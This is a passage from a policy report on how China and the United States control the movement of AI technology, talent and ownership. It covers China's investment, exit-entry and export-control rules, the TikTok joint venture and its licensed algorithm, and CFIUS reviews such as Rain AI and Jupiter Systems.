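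This would have made the legal case against the Manus sale easier, because officials could have started from what the founders took out of the country instead of having to argue that Meta had invested in China.

Article 13 deals with knowledge that people carry in their heads. When investors need permission to export a technology, they also need permission to transfer it by:

- sending technical staff abroad
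- organising people to work in another country
- giving technical guidance across the border
- arranging training abroad.

If the state prohibits the export altogether, investors cannot legally use these methods. An engineer who spends three months in Singapore teaching a new team could therefore break the rules without taking any files. Much of a developer's tacit knowledge moves this way, as it did between the British laser laboratories. But Article 13 applies only to technologies that other rules already control, so its effect depends on which technologies they list.

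The fines are low. Companies that make a prohibited investment and then ignore an order to stop face a maximum fine of 1 percent of the amount invested, or $100,000 on a $10 million investment, according to the English text in Xinhua's *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment* (the title should read "outbound investment"). The other penalties are more serious. Officials can confiscate illegal gains, order the investor to dispose of shares and assets, and bar the investor from investing abroad for up to three years.

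The regulation leaves the detailed rules for individual residents to later measures. The scope, procedure and thresholds of the security review also await further rules, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The firm thinks a company may fall under the regulation if its founders have to be in China, even temporarily. A founder who has emigrated and builds everything abroad should fall outside it, since it applies to investors within China.

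China also investigated AI start-ups that had moved abroad, including Manus, for possible breaches of export-control law, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

### Engineers who travel

In late May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Ghosh (2026) noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify this either.

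The exit-and-entry regulation, Order No. 841, is public and narrower. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken rules on export control or technology trade and the violation may endanger the security of China's industry or technology.

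The same article lets officials bar people from leaving for passport fraud or for crimes abroad that endanger national security, but those bans last between six months and three years. The ban for technology violations has no stated maximum and, unlike the ban for passport fraud, does not require an earlier penalty. The authority must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but Article 6 lets it withhold both if disclosure might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

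CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese export-control centre, concludes that Article 4 of the State Council's exit and entry rules provides a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one reportedly imposed on the Manus founders in March. Officials could now openly impose such bans on people in a similar position.

*841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains that Order No. 841 creates no general requirement for approval to leave the country. If Alibaba's engineers do need approval for every trip, that requirement has some other basis. Order No. 841 does not stop an engineer who has broken no export rule from resigning and taking a job in California.

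In practice, it may be hard to tell when a job change becomes a transfer of controlled technology. An engineer who joins a foreign competitor will use what they learned at the old job, and some of it may involve a controlled technology. As the list of such technologies grows, more engineers have to worry about being stopped at the airport when they try to leave China.

### Are people the scarce asset?

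Travel controls make sense if a small number of people would be hard to replace. The best available evidence on a Chinese developer is Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Stanford University's Hoover Institution, 2025), which traces the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five research papers.

China can evidently train most of a leading AI team at home. Of the 223 people, 201 had known affiliations, and more than half of these, 111, had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year.

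In June 2026, the Hoover Institution updated its analysis to cover two more papers and found similar proportions. The number of authors had grown to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers in China.

For ownership policy, the more useful finding is that DeepSeek kept crediting the same small core of contributors from January 2024 to April 2026, while adding more than a hundred other authors. In 2025, 31 people had contributed to all five papers, and the update found 31 who had contributed to all seven. Anyone on all seven must also have worked on the first five, so these should be essentially the same people.

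This suggests that DeepSeek can find capable researchers fairly easily, but that a few dozen people have most of the experience of building successive models. That would explain why the reported travel approvals apply only to top staff. But authorship doesn't show what would happen if these people left, and a paper can credit someone who has already gone. The core group also seems to have stayed together before the exit-and-entry regulation existed, so pay, interesting work and loyalty may do more to keep people than a travel ban.

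Some of the career data may belong to other people with the same names. Zegart and Johnston matched names automatically to a database of publications, and the results place DeepSeek authors at an American children's hospital and a Japanese drug company. Such mismatches would affect the figures on foreign experience more than the count of people who appear on every paper.

### Selling access and transferring technology

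China's export catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export and others that need a licence. In 2020 the government used it to control recommendation algorithms like TikTok's. The existing AI entries were so narrow that they might not have covered an agent such as Manus.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls, along with 17 in biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents, information processing and methods for making many chips work together in computing clusters. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ministries would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on key sensitive national data, and behind agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.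 They would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious software. Exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

The proposal distinguishes between selling the use of a model and transferring the technology. When a foreign customer uses a Chinese model through an API, which connects the customer's software to the developer's servers, only questions and answers cross the border. The developer keeps the weights and can end the service at any time. If the developer installs the model on the customer's servers, the customer may be able to copy it, alter it and keep using it after the relationship ends.

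The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained how the controls would apply to models that contain restricted technology, as 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for Xinhua. The main cases are:

| How foreigners get the model | Who holds the weights | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | The developer | No export control |
| A small version on the user's own device | The user | No export control |
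| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | The developer | Automatic licence available |
| Installation on a customer's servers abroad | The customer | Export licence |
| Open release | Anyone | Automatic licence |

The ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Officials presumably allow the exception for small versions, even though those weights leave China, because a model that fits on a phone contains much less of the developer's best work.

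China treats open releases leniently even though they give the weights to everyone. As with American open-weight models, the team that will build the next model stays in the country. Through the licence, the government also learns in advance what a company plans to publish.

The October draft is milder than the ideas officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai a few months earlier. AsiaOne reported in July that the commerce ministry had led talks about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also considered making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed keeping the most sensitive models out of public release or restricting them to domestic use. The draft does not restrict online access, but the government could still add a separate limit for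 future models.

Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Registration can be quick. Six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had completed it for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

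Once the catalogue is final, the two regulations will also apply more widely. Under Article 13 of the investment regulation, a new agent company that wanted to move its engineers to Singapore might need an export licence for what they know. If the engineers moved without a licence, officials could stop them from leaving China the next time they visited.

The controls leave foreign competitors some ways to obtain Chinese AI technology and talent. A competitor can buy API access, collect many answers and use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. It can also read Chinese research papers, since the draft exempts technology that is already public, or hire Chinese researchers who have never worked in China. The controls do little to keep compute in China, but the country's main difficulty with compute is obtaining chips.

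### The official defence

The commerce ministry says that the catalogue revision is routine and targets no country. It argues that other major economies control similar technologies, that most Chinese AI technology will remain free to export, and that it consulted leading companies beforehand. It also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Such removals would matter a lot in AI, where a restricted method could become ordinary within a year.

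China's immigration authority told the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, that the new regulation would not affect normal travel for tourism, study or business. In the newspaper's article *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), an unnamed professor at China's police university says that a travel ban requires both a violation and a possible danger to security. The article also notes that the United States and Australia can refuse passports on security grounds.

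The comparison is partly fair. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June went further than the Chinese draft, which lets foreigners use restricted models online. But the American passport rule, as the *Global Times* describes it, requires the secretary of state to find that a person's activities abroad are causing or likely to cause serious damage. The Chinese rule requires only that a violation "may endanger" industrial or technological security, and the authority can keep its reasons secret.

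Uncertainty can deter people the government did not mean to target. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes alarm among ordinary citizens and foreign businesses in the weeks before the regulation took effect.

### What founders and researchers lose

Restrictions on foreign buyers lower the value of a start-up long before anyone offers to buy it. Suppose an investor thinks a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of success. If it succeeds, an American company would pay $2 billion for it and the best Chinese buyer $1 billion. Excluding the American buyer cuts the start-up's expected value from $200 million to $100 million, so the founders have to give up more of the company to raise the same money.

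The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* warns that the April guidance could further separate Chinese technology companies from Western venture capital. Chinese investors can replace some of that capital, as they did in Manus's October funding round. But Manus already had large revenues, so its success is little evidence that a founder with only an idea could raise money from them.

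The Manus order had already given founders a reason to leave China early, and the rules strengthen it. A founder who waits until the product works may now need permission for the investment, the technology and perhaps their own travel. If Mayer Brown is right that even a temporary presence in China can be enough for the rules to apply, founders who have left also have a reason not to return to hire people or do research.

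Analysts quoted by The Times of India expect joint ventures, licensing agreements and shared research projects with foreign partners to need more approvals. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks the investment regulation could make it harder for Europe to benefit from Chinese AI expertise. James Zimmerman, who chairs the American Chamber of Commerce in China, considered it too early to say that foreign companies should substantially change their relations with Chinese partners. The October draft would, however, ease some cooperation by making joint research that uses foreign resources eligible for automatic licences.

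The travel rules may harm China most by discouraging researchers abroad from returning. The Hoover update found that 70 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors had ended up in China. The 80 authors with American experience were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. These researchers could go home knowing they could leave again. If Chinese researchers abroad now doubt this, the rules may keep some experts in China but lead others to stay away.

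## The forced sale of TikTok and the dispute over its algorithm

TikTok uses a recommendation algorithm to pick an endless series of short videos for each user. ByteDance, a Beijing company, built both the app and the algorithm. From 2020 the United States tried to make ByteDance give up TikTok's American business, while China tried to keep the algorithm from going with it. They reached a compromise in January 2026. A group of mostly American investors took a majority stake in a new company that runs the American app, while ByteDance kept the algorithm and licensed a copy to the new company.

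In the Manus case, China returned a whole development team to its founders. The TikTok settlement was a harder attempt to separate a working AI system from the organisation that keeps improving it.

### The orders of August 2020

On 6 August 2020 President Trump issued an order that would have banned American dealings with ByteDance. On 14 August he ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. The legal basis for the sale was ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers. ByteDance had merged it into TikTok without first asking CFIUS for clearance.

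Two weeks later, China's commerce and science ministries revised the country's list of export-controlled technologies for the first time since 2008. One new entry covered technology that analyses data to push personalised information to users, as TikTok does, though the entry did not name the app. Companies now needed a licence to export such technology. ByteDance could still sell its American business, but it needed Beijing's permission to include the algorithm, which many buyers wanted most.

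American courts blocked the first order that autumn, and President Biden revoked it in June 2021. The order to sell still stood while ByteDance and CFIUS negotiated over safeguards. ByteDance's main offer was Project Texas, which Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* describes as a large effort to isolate American data. Oracle, an American software company, would store the data in the United States, and a separate TikTok unit, US Data Security (USDS), would look after it. ByteDance later confirmed that its employees had looked at journalists' data during an internal investigation, which made such promises harder to believe.

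### How the algorithm chooses a video

TikTok has not published its full system, but large video apps generally work in much the same way:

1. A fast model narrows millions of videos to a short list that might suit the user.
2. A slower model predicts how the user would react to each video on the list.
3. A formula turns those predictions into one score per video.
4. Further rules remove forbidden videos and near-duplicates, and the app shows the highest scorers.
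5. The app records what the user does next, and the models learn from it.

To make its predictions, the system keeps a list of numbers for each user and for each video. Training adjusts the lists so that a user's numbers fit well with those of videos the user watched to the end and poorly with those of videos the user skipped.

In December 2021 the *New York Times* described an internal TikTok document with a simplified version of the formula:

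score = *P*(like) × *V*(like) + *P*(comment) × *V*(comment) + *E*(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + *P*(play) × *V*(play)

Each *P* is the predicted chance of an action, *E* is the predicted viewing time, and each *V* is the value the company places on that action. Suppose a like and a comment are each worth 10, a second of viewing 0.1 and a play 1. The predictions below are invented.

| | Like | Comment | Seconds | Play | Score | Score if a comment is worth 20 |
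|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance clip | 10% | 1% | 12 | 90% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Political clip | 5% | 8% | 10 | 80% | 3.1 | 3.9 |

Suppose the algorithm ranks a dance clip above a political clip. If someone doubles the value it assigns to a comment, the political clip moves ahead, even though the predictions of how viewers will respond haven't changed. Whoever sets these values therefore influences what millions of people see. Retraining the model on new data improves the predictions but does not by itself change the values, so a new owner could retrain the whole model and still keep the old owner's priorities.

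### Why a copy loses its value

A copied recommendation model goes out of date even faster than a copied language model, because it has learned nothing about new videos or changes in users' tastes since the copy was made. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper by ByteDance engineers, describes a recommendation system that learns continuously from users' actions and sends the updated parameters to its live servers every few minutes. In the engineers' tests, more frequent updates gave better predictions.

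A company that has the users can easily repair this kind of ageing. The repair requires fresh data, chips and a working training system. The American app has plenty of data, with 82 million daily users according to Legis1.

The code ages more slowly but is harder to maintain without the people who wrote it. Engineers keep adding signals for the models to learn from, testing changes on small groups of users and repairing faults. TikTok told a federal appeals court in May 2024 that an entirely new team would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. The passage appears in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026), a filing on behalf of people challenging the sale. TikTok had reason to exaggerate because it was trying to defeat the divestiture law, and a buyer that hired some of the existing engineers would need less time. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours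 a hard line on China, lends the claim some support by noting that earlier attempts to check the app for security flaws stalled because there was so much code.

An outsider can also build a good recommendation system without TikTok's algorithm. *Monolith* explains much of ByteDance's general design, and Meta and YouTube both run rival short-video feeds. The algorithm's value therefore comes less from a secret formula than from the combination of users, data and an experienced team, and a seller can transfer some of these while keeping the others.

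### The divestiture law and its deadline

In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok. If it didn't sell by then, app stores and hosting companies that kept the app available would face penalties of up to $5,000 per American user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users.

A sale could satisfy the law only if the President found that it ended a foreign adversary's control of the app and ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance. Ending control meant, among other things, reducing ByteDance's stake to below 20 percent. An operational relationship included an agreement to share data and "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

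These two conditions reflect the American government's two fears. Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work, so Beijing might obtain data on American users through ByteDance. It might also have ByteDance promote or suppress videos for political purposes. According to Tech Policy Press, TikTok replied that a sale on these terms was commercially, legally and technically impossible, especially within 270 days.

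In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected TikTok's free-speech challenge and upheld the law on 17 January, two days before the deadline. The justices relied on the risk to users' data and did not decide whether the fear of manipulated content would have justified the law by itself. The ruling thus gave firmer legal support to the rules on data than to those on the algorithm.

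TikTok switched off its American service on 18 January and restored it within hours, after President-elect Trump promised an extension. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if binding sale agreements already existed. Trump granted five during 2025 and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The department also wrote to companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle about their continued business with TikTok. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the department's reasoning would let a president set aside Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient.

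In September 2025 Trump approved the outline of a sale and declared that it would meet the law's conditions once the parties signed the detailed agreements. The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last extension was due to expire.

### Who does what in the joint venture

The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, grew out of the unit that ByteDance had set up for Project Texas. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, three managing investors hold 15 percent each: Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. ByteDance holds 19.9 percent. The remaining 35.1 percent belongs to a group that includes Michael Dell's family office and affiliates of the American investment firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic.

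Many of these smaller investors have a stake in both ByteDance and the venture. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold nearly a third of the venture. Together with ByteDance, they own about half. The American firms among them have no obvious reason to help Chinese intelligence, but they profit if ByteDance does well, so they have less reason to push for a complete break.

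| Task | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Owning the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses a copy to the venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating it | The venture, on American users' data |
| Storing the data and the algorithm | Oracle's American cloud |
| Inspecting the source code | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Setting the rules on forbidden content | The venture |
| Advertising, online shopping, marketing and links to the global app | American companies that ByteDance wholly owns |

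The founding press release leaves out the first of these arrangements. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) reported that the January announcement did not make clear who owns the algorithm. A later Congressional Research Service analysis, summarised by Legis1, states that ByteDance still owns the intellectual property. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, had explained the last arrangement in a December letter to staff, which Zhang and Xing reported in *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture* (2025).

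Chew has one of the seven seats on the venture's board. Under American rules, an investor with a similar minority stake and one seat in seven would usually not control a company. But ByteDance is also the venture's licensor and runs its advertising, so it may have more influence than its shares and board seat suggest. The venture has not published the licence, so outsiders can't tell whether ByteDance has the right to withdraw it or raise its price.

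### The licence and the ban on cooperation

Whether the licence breaks the ban on cooperation depends mainly on what ByteDance does after it hands over a copy of the algorithm. If the venture's own engineers do all the later work, defenders can reasonably argue that ByteDance isn't cooperating in operating the algorithm. But the American app would then receive none of ByteDance's later improvements, and the two versions would gradually diverge. If ByteDance supplies new versions, the American app can keep up, but it is hard to see how that wouldn't count as cooperation.

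A former TikTok employee, whom the court allowed to sue as John Doe, alleges that the venture and ByteDance never really separated. According to Ballou's filing, the venture has too few engineers and relies on ByteDance staff to maintain the app. The two companies share AI models and office software and approve new features together, including one that collects users' precise location. A ByteDance subsidiary was still the app's publisher in the American app stores. No court has tested these claims. Doe has a grievance because he lost his job in the reorganisation, and he holds ByteDance shares, but as a former employee he may have first-hand knowledge.

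The most detailed official defence is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, was interpreting an older and narrower ban from 2022 on TikTok on federal devices. It concluded in July that the ban no longer applied because ByteDance neither provides nor develops the American app and does not own the venture that does. Three parts of its reasoning are relevant to the algorithm.

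The office reasoned that the venture was revising the app's most important software by retraining the algorithm, so the current code was no longer ByteDance's work. But retraining replaces the model's learned numbers, while the code that defines the model, collects its signals and computes the scores can stay exactly as ByteDance wrote it.

The office relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel, which said that ByteDance's staff may not "directly" retrieve data from the secure American system. Doe's account could also be true, because it describes an indirect route in which the venture's data scientists run searches they design with ByteDance employees and often send the results back to them.

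The 2022 law covers apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance. The office took this to mean a controlling stake, and quoted a court's view that a reasonable person might regard a company's largest shareholder as its owner. Trivium China points out that ByteDance is the venture's largest single shareholder. The office avoided counting ByteDance as the owner by treating the three managing investors as one owner with 45 percent.

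The office's reading of "owned" is still defensible, since few people would say that someone with a few shares of Meta owns the company, and the 2024 law allows stakes below 20 percent. The office also concedes in its opinion that its interpretation could be open to question if the facts were different. The opinion's main weakness is that nearly all the facts it relies on come from the venture.

Ballou's clients, among them two investors in TikTok's competitors, asked the appeals court in Washington to rule that the approval of the sale was unlawful. The government has argued that they sued too late and lack standing, meaning they have no injury of their own that a court could remedy. In July 2026 the court left that argument to the judges who will hear the full case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The judges could therefore dismiss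 the case without deciding what counts as cooperation over an algorithm.

### What Washington obtained

The American government made the most progress on data. American users' records are in Oracle's cloud, outside auditors check the security programme, and ByteDance no longer owns a majority of the company responsible for that programme. Fortune (2026) notes that the arrangement looks much like a plan ByteDance itself proposed years earlier. That plan, Project Texas, included storage with Oracle and outside review of the code. The change of ownership is new, and it matters because the venture's board can now refuse a request from ByteDance, which a ByteDance subsidiary would have found difficult.

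There is less reason for confidence about content. The venture sets the rules on what users may post, but the feed depends much more on how permitted videos are ranked than on which videos are removed. Retraining the model on American data would remove a bias it had learned from manipulated data, but might not remove one in the code or in the values that the formula assigns to comments and viewing time. Inspectors can look for such a bias, but in the example above, changing one number was enough to change the result, and inspectors cannot tell from the code alone whether a comment should count for 10 or 20.

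Outsiders have little evidence of how well the inspections work. In May 2026, Democratic senator Markey (2026) wrote to the venture's chief executive that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards. Markey had criticised the 2024 law as rushed, but he considered the security risk real.

Some users complained of irrelevant foreign videos in their feeds soon after the sale. The venture blamed a fault at an Oracle data centre. The problems lasted a few days, during a move between data centres, so they reveal little about whether the sale made the algorithm worse in the long term.

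The best argument for the settlement is that the venture could come to depend less on ByteDance. It has the users and the data, and if it recruits enough good engineers, its version of the algorithm could become a separate product within a few years. But the owners would have to want this, and a shareholder in both companies may see little reason to pay twice for the same research.

### What Beijing kept

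China was mainly concerned about losing a technology. Its commerce ministry said in March 2023 that it would firmly oppose a forced sale and that any sale would need its approval under China's export rules. When the two governments agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025, Chinese officials described the arrangement for the algorithm as a licence. Trump publicly thanked Xi Jinping for approving the final deal.

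China did well in the dispute over the algorithm. ByteDance kept the algorithm, the engineers who improve it and the advertising business that pays for them. The Americans received a copy, which would have become outdated quickly without their own data and staff. China also showed that one entry on an export list could give it a say in the sale of an American business. China's October 2026 proposal on AI exports similarly distinguishes selling the use of a model from handing over the technology.

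ByteDance still gave up most of the company that operates its American app. Ballou puts the venture's price at $14 billion, whereas analysts had valued the American business at $40 to $50 billion. He attributes the gap to favouritism, because several buyers or their leaders had given money to Trump's political causes or done business with his family's companies. The terms may also explain part of the gap, since the buyers had to license the algorithm and leave advertising and shopping to ByteDance.

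A rival group led by the businessman Frank McCourt offered $20 billion and planned to replace the algorithm with its own technology. If that offer was sound, TikTok's American users and brand were worth more than the final price even without ByteDance's algorithm. McCourt's plan would also have separated TikTok from ByteDance more cleanly, because the buyer would not have needed a licence from ByteDance. But McCourt never had to show that users would stay once the recommendations changed.

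The American government has since treated the matter as closed. On 10 August 2026, Vought told federal agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) that employees may use TikTok on government devices again. *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cites experts who conclude that the restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), by an American critic of the original ban, likewise notes that users never had to download a new app.

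Both criticisms are partly unfair, because the 2024 law was openly about ownership. Congress acted because of what ByteDance could be made to do, without waiting for proof that the company had done it. A change of owner is a good reason to lift the restrictions if it removes that possibility, which for the algorithm depends on who now writes its code.

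## American review of foreign buyers and shareholders

Congress wrote the TikTok law with one company in mind. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) normally reviews foreign purchases of American AI companies. Since 2018, Congress and successive presidents have told the committee to review small stakes that let an investor follow a company's research, as well as takeovers, and to consider American leadership in technology. Over the same period, state funds from the Persian Gulf have bought shares in several of the leading American AI developers with little public resistance from Washington. The broader reviews have not prevented these investments because reviewers care more about an investor's rights and its ties to China than about how much money it invests.

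### From takeovers to technological leadership

The original 1988 statute covered deals that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. A 2018 law extended review to some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or data.

That law relies largely on the export-control lists to decide which technologies count, so the committee's authority over small stakes can shrink when the Commerce Department removes an item from them, as it did with model weights in November 2026. A start-up that only trains models may now have nothing on the lists. A foreign investor could then take a seat on its board without a review, unless another part of the law applies, such as the part on sensitive data. The developer of a popular chatbot may well hold such data, but Lintel probably doesn't. A foreign takeover of either company would still come under review.

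President Biden's Executive Order 14083, issued in September 2022, directed CFIUS to consider how a deal would affect American leadership in AI and several other technologies. CFIUS notes that the order also covers supply chains, cybersecurity, sensitive data and investment trends across an industry. Trends matter because a foreign buyer may gain little from acquiring one small robotics start-up but much more from acquiring several. The order gave CFIUS no new powers, and the statute already listed technological leadership as a factor. It mainly clarified for reviewers and companies which technologies the president had in mind.

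President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 promised allied investors a faster process, with restrictions that ease in proportion to their "verifiable distance and independence" from foreign adversaries. It sought tighter rules for those adversaries, including powers to keep them away from American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI. NSM-25, the Biden memorandum of 2024, had told the committee to look at information. The new policy added talent and operations, which are much closer to the idea of development capacity.

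In its strategy of August 2026, the White House told CFIUS to consider American technology leadership when it assesses risk, with three points in mind:

- whether the technology is available abroad
- how feasible its military and other security uses are
- how far the deal may advance American innovation, resilience or security.

The points in the instruction can count for a deal as well as against it. If three European companies already sell robot software as good as Lintel's, blocking a sale to Vasa would protect very little. If Vasa promised to build a research centre in Ohio and pay for more chips, the last point would count in favour of the deal.

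The White House also wants two changes that would require action by Congress. The first would expand the committee's jurisdiction over critical technologies, which could close the gap for start-ups that only train models. The second would allow monitoring of certain "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company sets up a new American business instead of buying one. For example, Vasa could open a laboratory next door to Lintel and offer Lintel's engineers double their pay, and the committee would have no purchase to review. The 2025 policy sought stronger authority over greenfield investment, but the 2026 strategy mentions only monitoring, and only where the risk is "acutely high".

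The law firm Covington says technology leadership already influences cases. Officials are debating whether any foreign company, even one from an allied country, should be allowed to buy the only qualified supplier to an important weapons programme. In the past, the committee usually cleared such deals once the buyer promised to keep supplying the Pentagon.

### What NSPM-11 left out

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and dropped its instruction to CFIUS on AI know-how. It also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance". The White House promised a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a new instruction, but companies would not be allowed to read it and so could not plan for it.

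The memorandum treats AI know-how mostly as something for the government to protect from theft. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. Through these, the government may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, test AI systems and strengthen data-centre security. The partnerships should also help companies resist distillation by rivals.

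Companies can decline this help. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national responsibility rather than leave it to business decisions. A stronger partnership between government and the laboratories would not stop a foreign buyer from acquiring their know-how legally, so investment review has to cover that route.

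The omission does not change the committee's legal powers, but founders and investors have lost NSM-25's list as a guide to what would concern reviewers. The August strategy restored the general aim of protecting American leadership but not the list.

### The figures for 2025

The committee's annual report to Congress is the main public record of its work. A notice is a full filing, and a declaration is a short form that the committee must answer within 30 days.

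| Committee activity | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Notices | 207 |
| Declarations | 140 |
| Notices that went to a second-stage investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61, of which the parties refiled 51 |
| Notices withdrawn and deals abandoned over security terms | 7 |
| Notices with a mitigation agreement | 17, or about 8% |
| Official inquiries into deals that nobody had filed | 62 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |

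The mitigation rate depends on what one counts. The committee cleared 15 notices under mitigation agreements and signed two more agreements for deals that the parties abandoned. These 17 match Covington's figure of 8 percent. Including temporary measures and conditions on withdrawals brings the total to 25 notices, or 12 percent. Covington put the rate at 15 percent in both 2022 and 2023. The law firm HSF Kramer considers the fall consistent with the 2025 investment policy, which criticised complex and open-ended agreements.

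Staff also look for deals that companies did not report. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened inquiries into 62 and requested filings in nine. Covington has seen many such inquiries into investors from allied countries.

The committee sorts companies by standard industry codes, and none of the codes is for AI, so these figures don't show how it treats AI companies. A model developer might appear under software publishing, computer systems design, scientific research or data processing. These categories account for 58 of the 200 notices in 2025 that did not concern real estate, but the codes don't show how many involved AI developers. Lintel might instead appear under industrial machinery.

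The report doesn't give outcomes by sector, and it counts a deal more than once if the parties withdraw and refile. It also can't include investors whose lawyers told them not to bid. A lower mitigation rate could mean that deals have become safer, but it could also mean that the committee has become more lenient or has fewer experienced people to negotiate terms. Covington describes heavy staff turnover and strained resources.

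The committee's staffing would matter a great deal if an AI developer were under a mitigation agreement, because someone would have to check who could see the code and research plans. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its staff made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 the year before. But the Treasury also set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists that year to examine technology for the committee. HSF Kramer expects more searching technical questions, including in AI cases.

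### Rain AI

Rain AI, a Silicon Valley start-up, designs AI chips modelled on the brain and tries to reduce their power use by moving less data. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an early investor. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million funding round.

Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported, citing unnamed people, that CFIUS had told the fund to unwind its investment. The data firm PitchBook recorded a sale of the stake to Grep VC, an American investment firm. The companies did not respond to questions and CFIUS would not comment, so the fund's exit is better documented than the order reported to have caused it.

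The report linked the case to American worries about Gulf investors' ties to China. Aramco had invested billions of dollars in the Chinese energy sector, and China was seeking closer relations with Saudi Arabia. Nobody has published the fund's rights in Rain AI. A lead investor often gets a board seat or regular technical reports, and either could have brought the stake under the 2018 law. Rain AI's technology was still at an early stage, so a review would have protected its engineers and plans more than any finished product.

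### Jupiter Systems

The Jupiter Systems case shows how slowly the review process can work. Jupiter's equipment, which displays many video feeds on a wall of screens, is part of American military and infrastructure systems. The Chinese group Suirui bought the company in 2020 without telling CFIUS, which did not request a filing until 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the committee found that a listed Chinese military company indirectly held an interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors.

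President Trump's order of July 2025 gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter. It also immediately restricted Suirui's access to Jupiter's source code, technical information, computer systems and American facilities (Paul, Weiss, 2026). Suirui had to give up both tangible and intangible assets, according to the Justice Department's complaint (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). After two extensions, the deadline passed on 3 February 2026, and Suirui still owned Jupiter. The Justice Department sued six days later, in its first lawsuit to enforce such an order.

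On 26 May a federal court decided to transfer control of Jupiter to a receiver, an outsider who runs a company under a court's supervision. According to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), the receiver is to stay in charge until the sale is complete.

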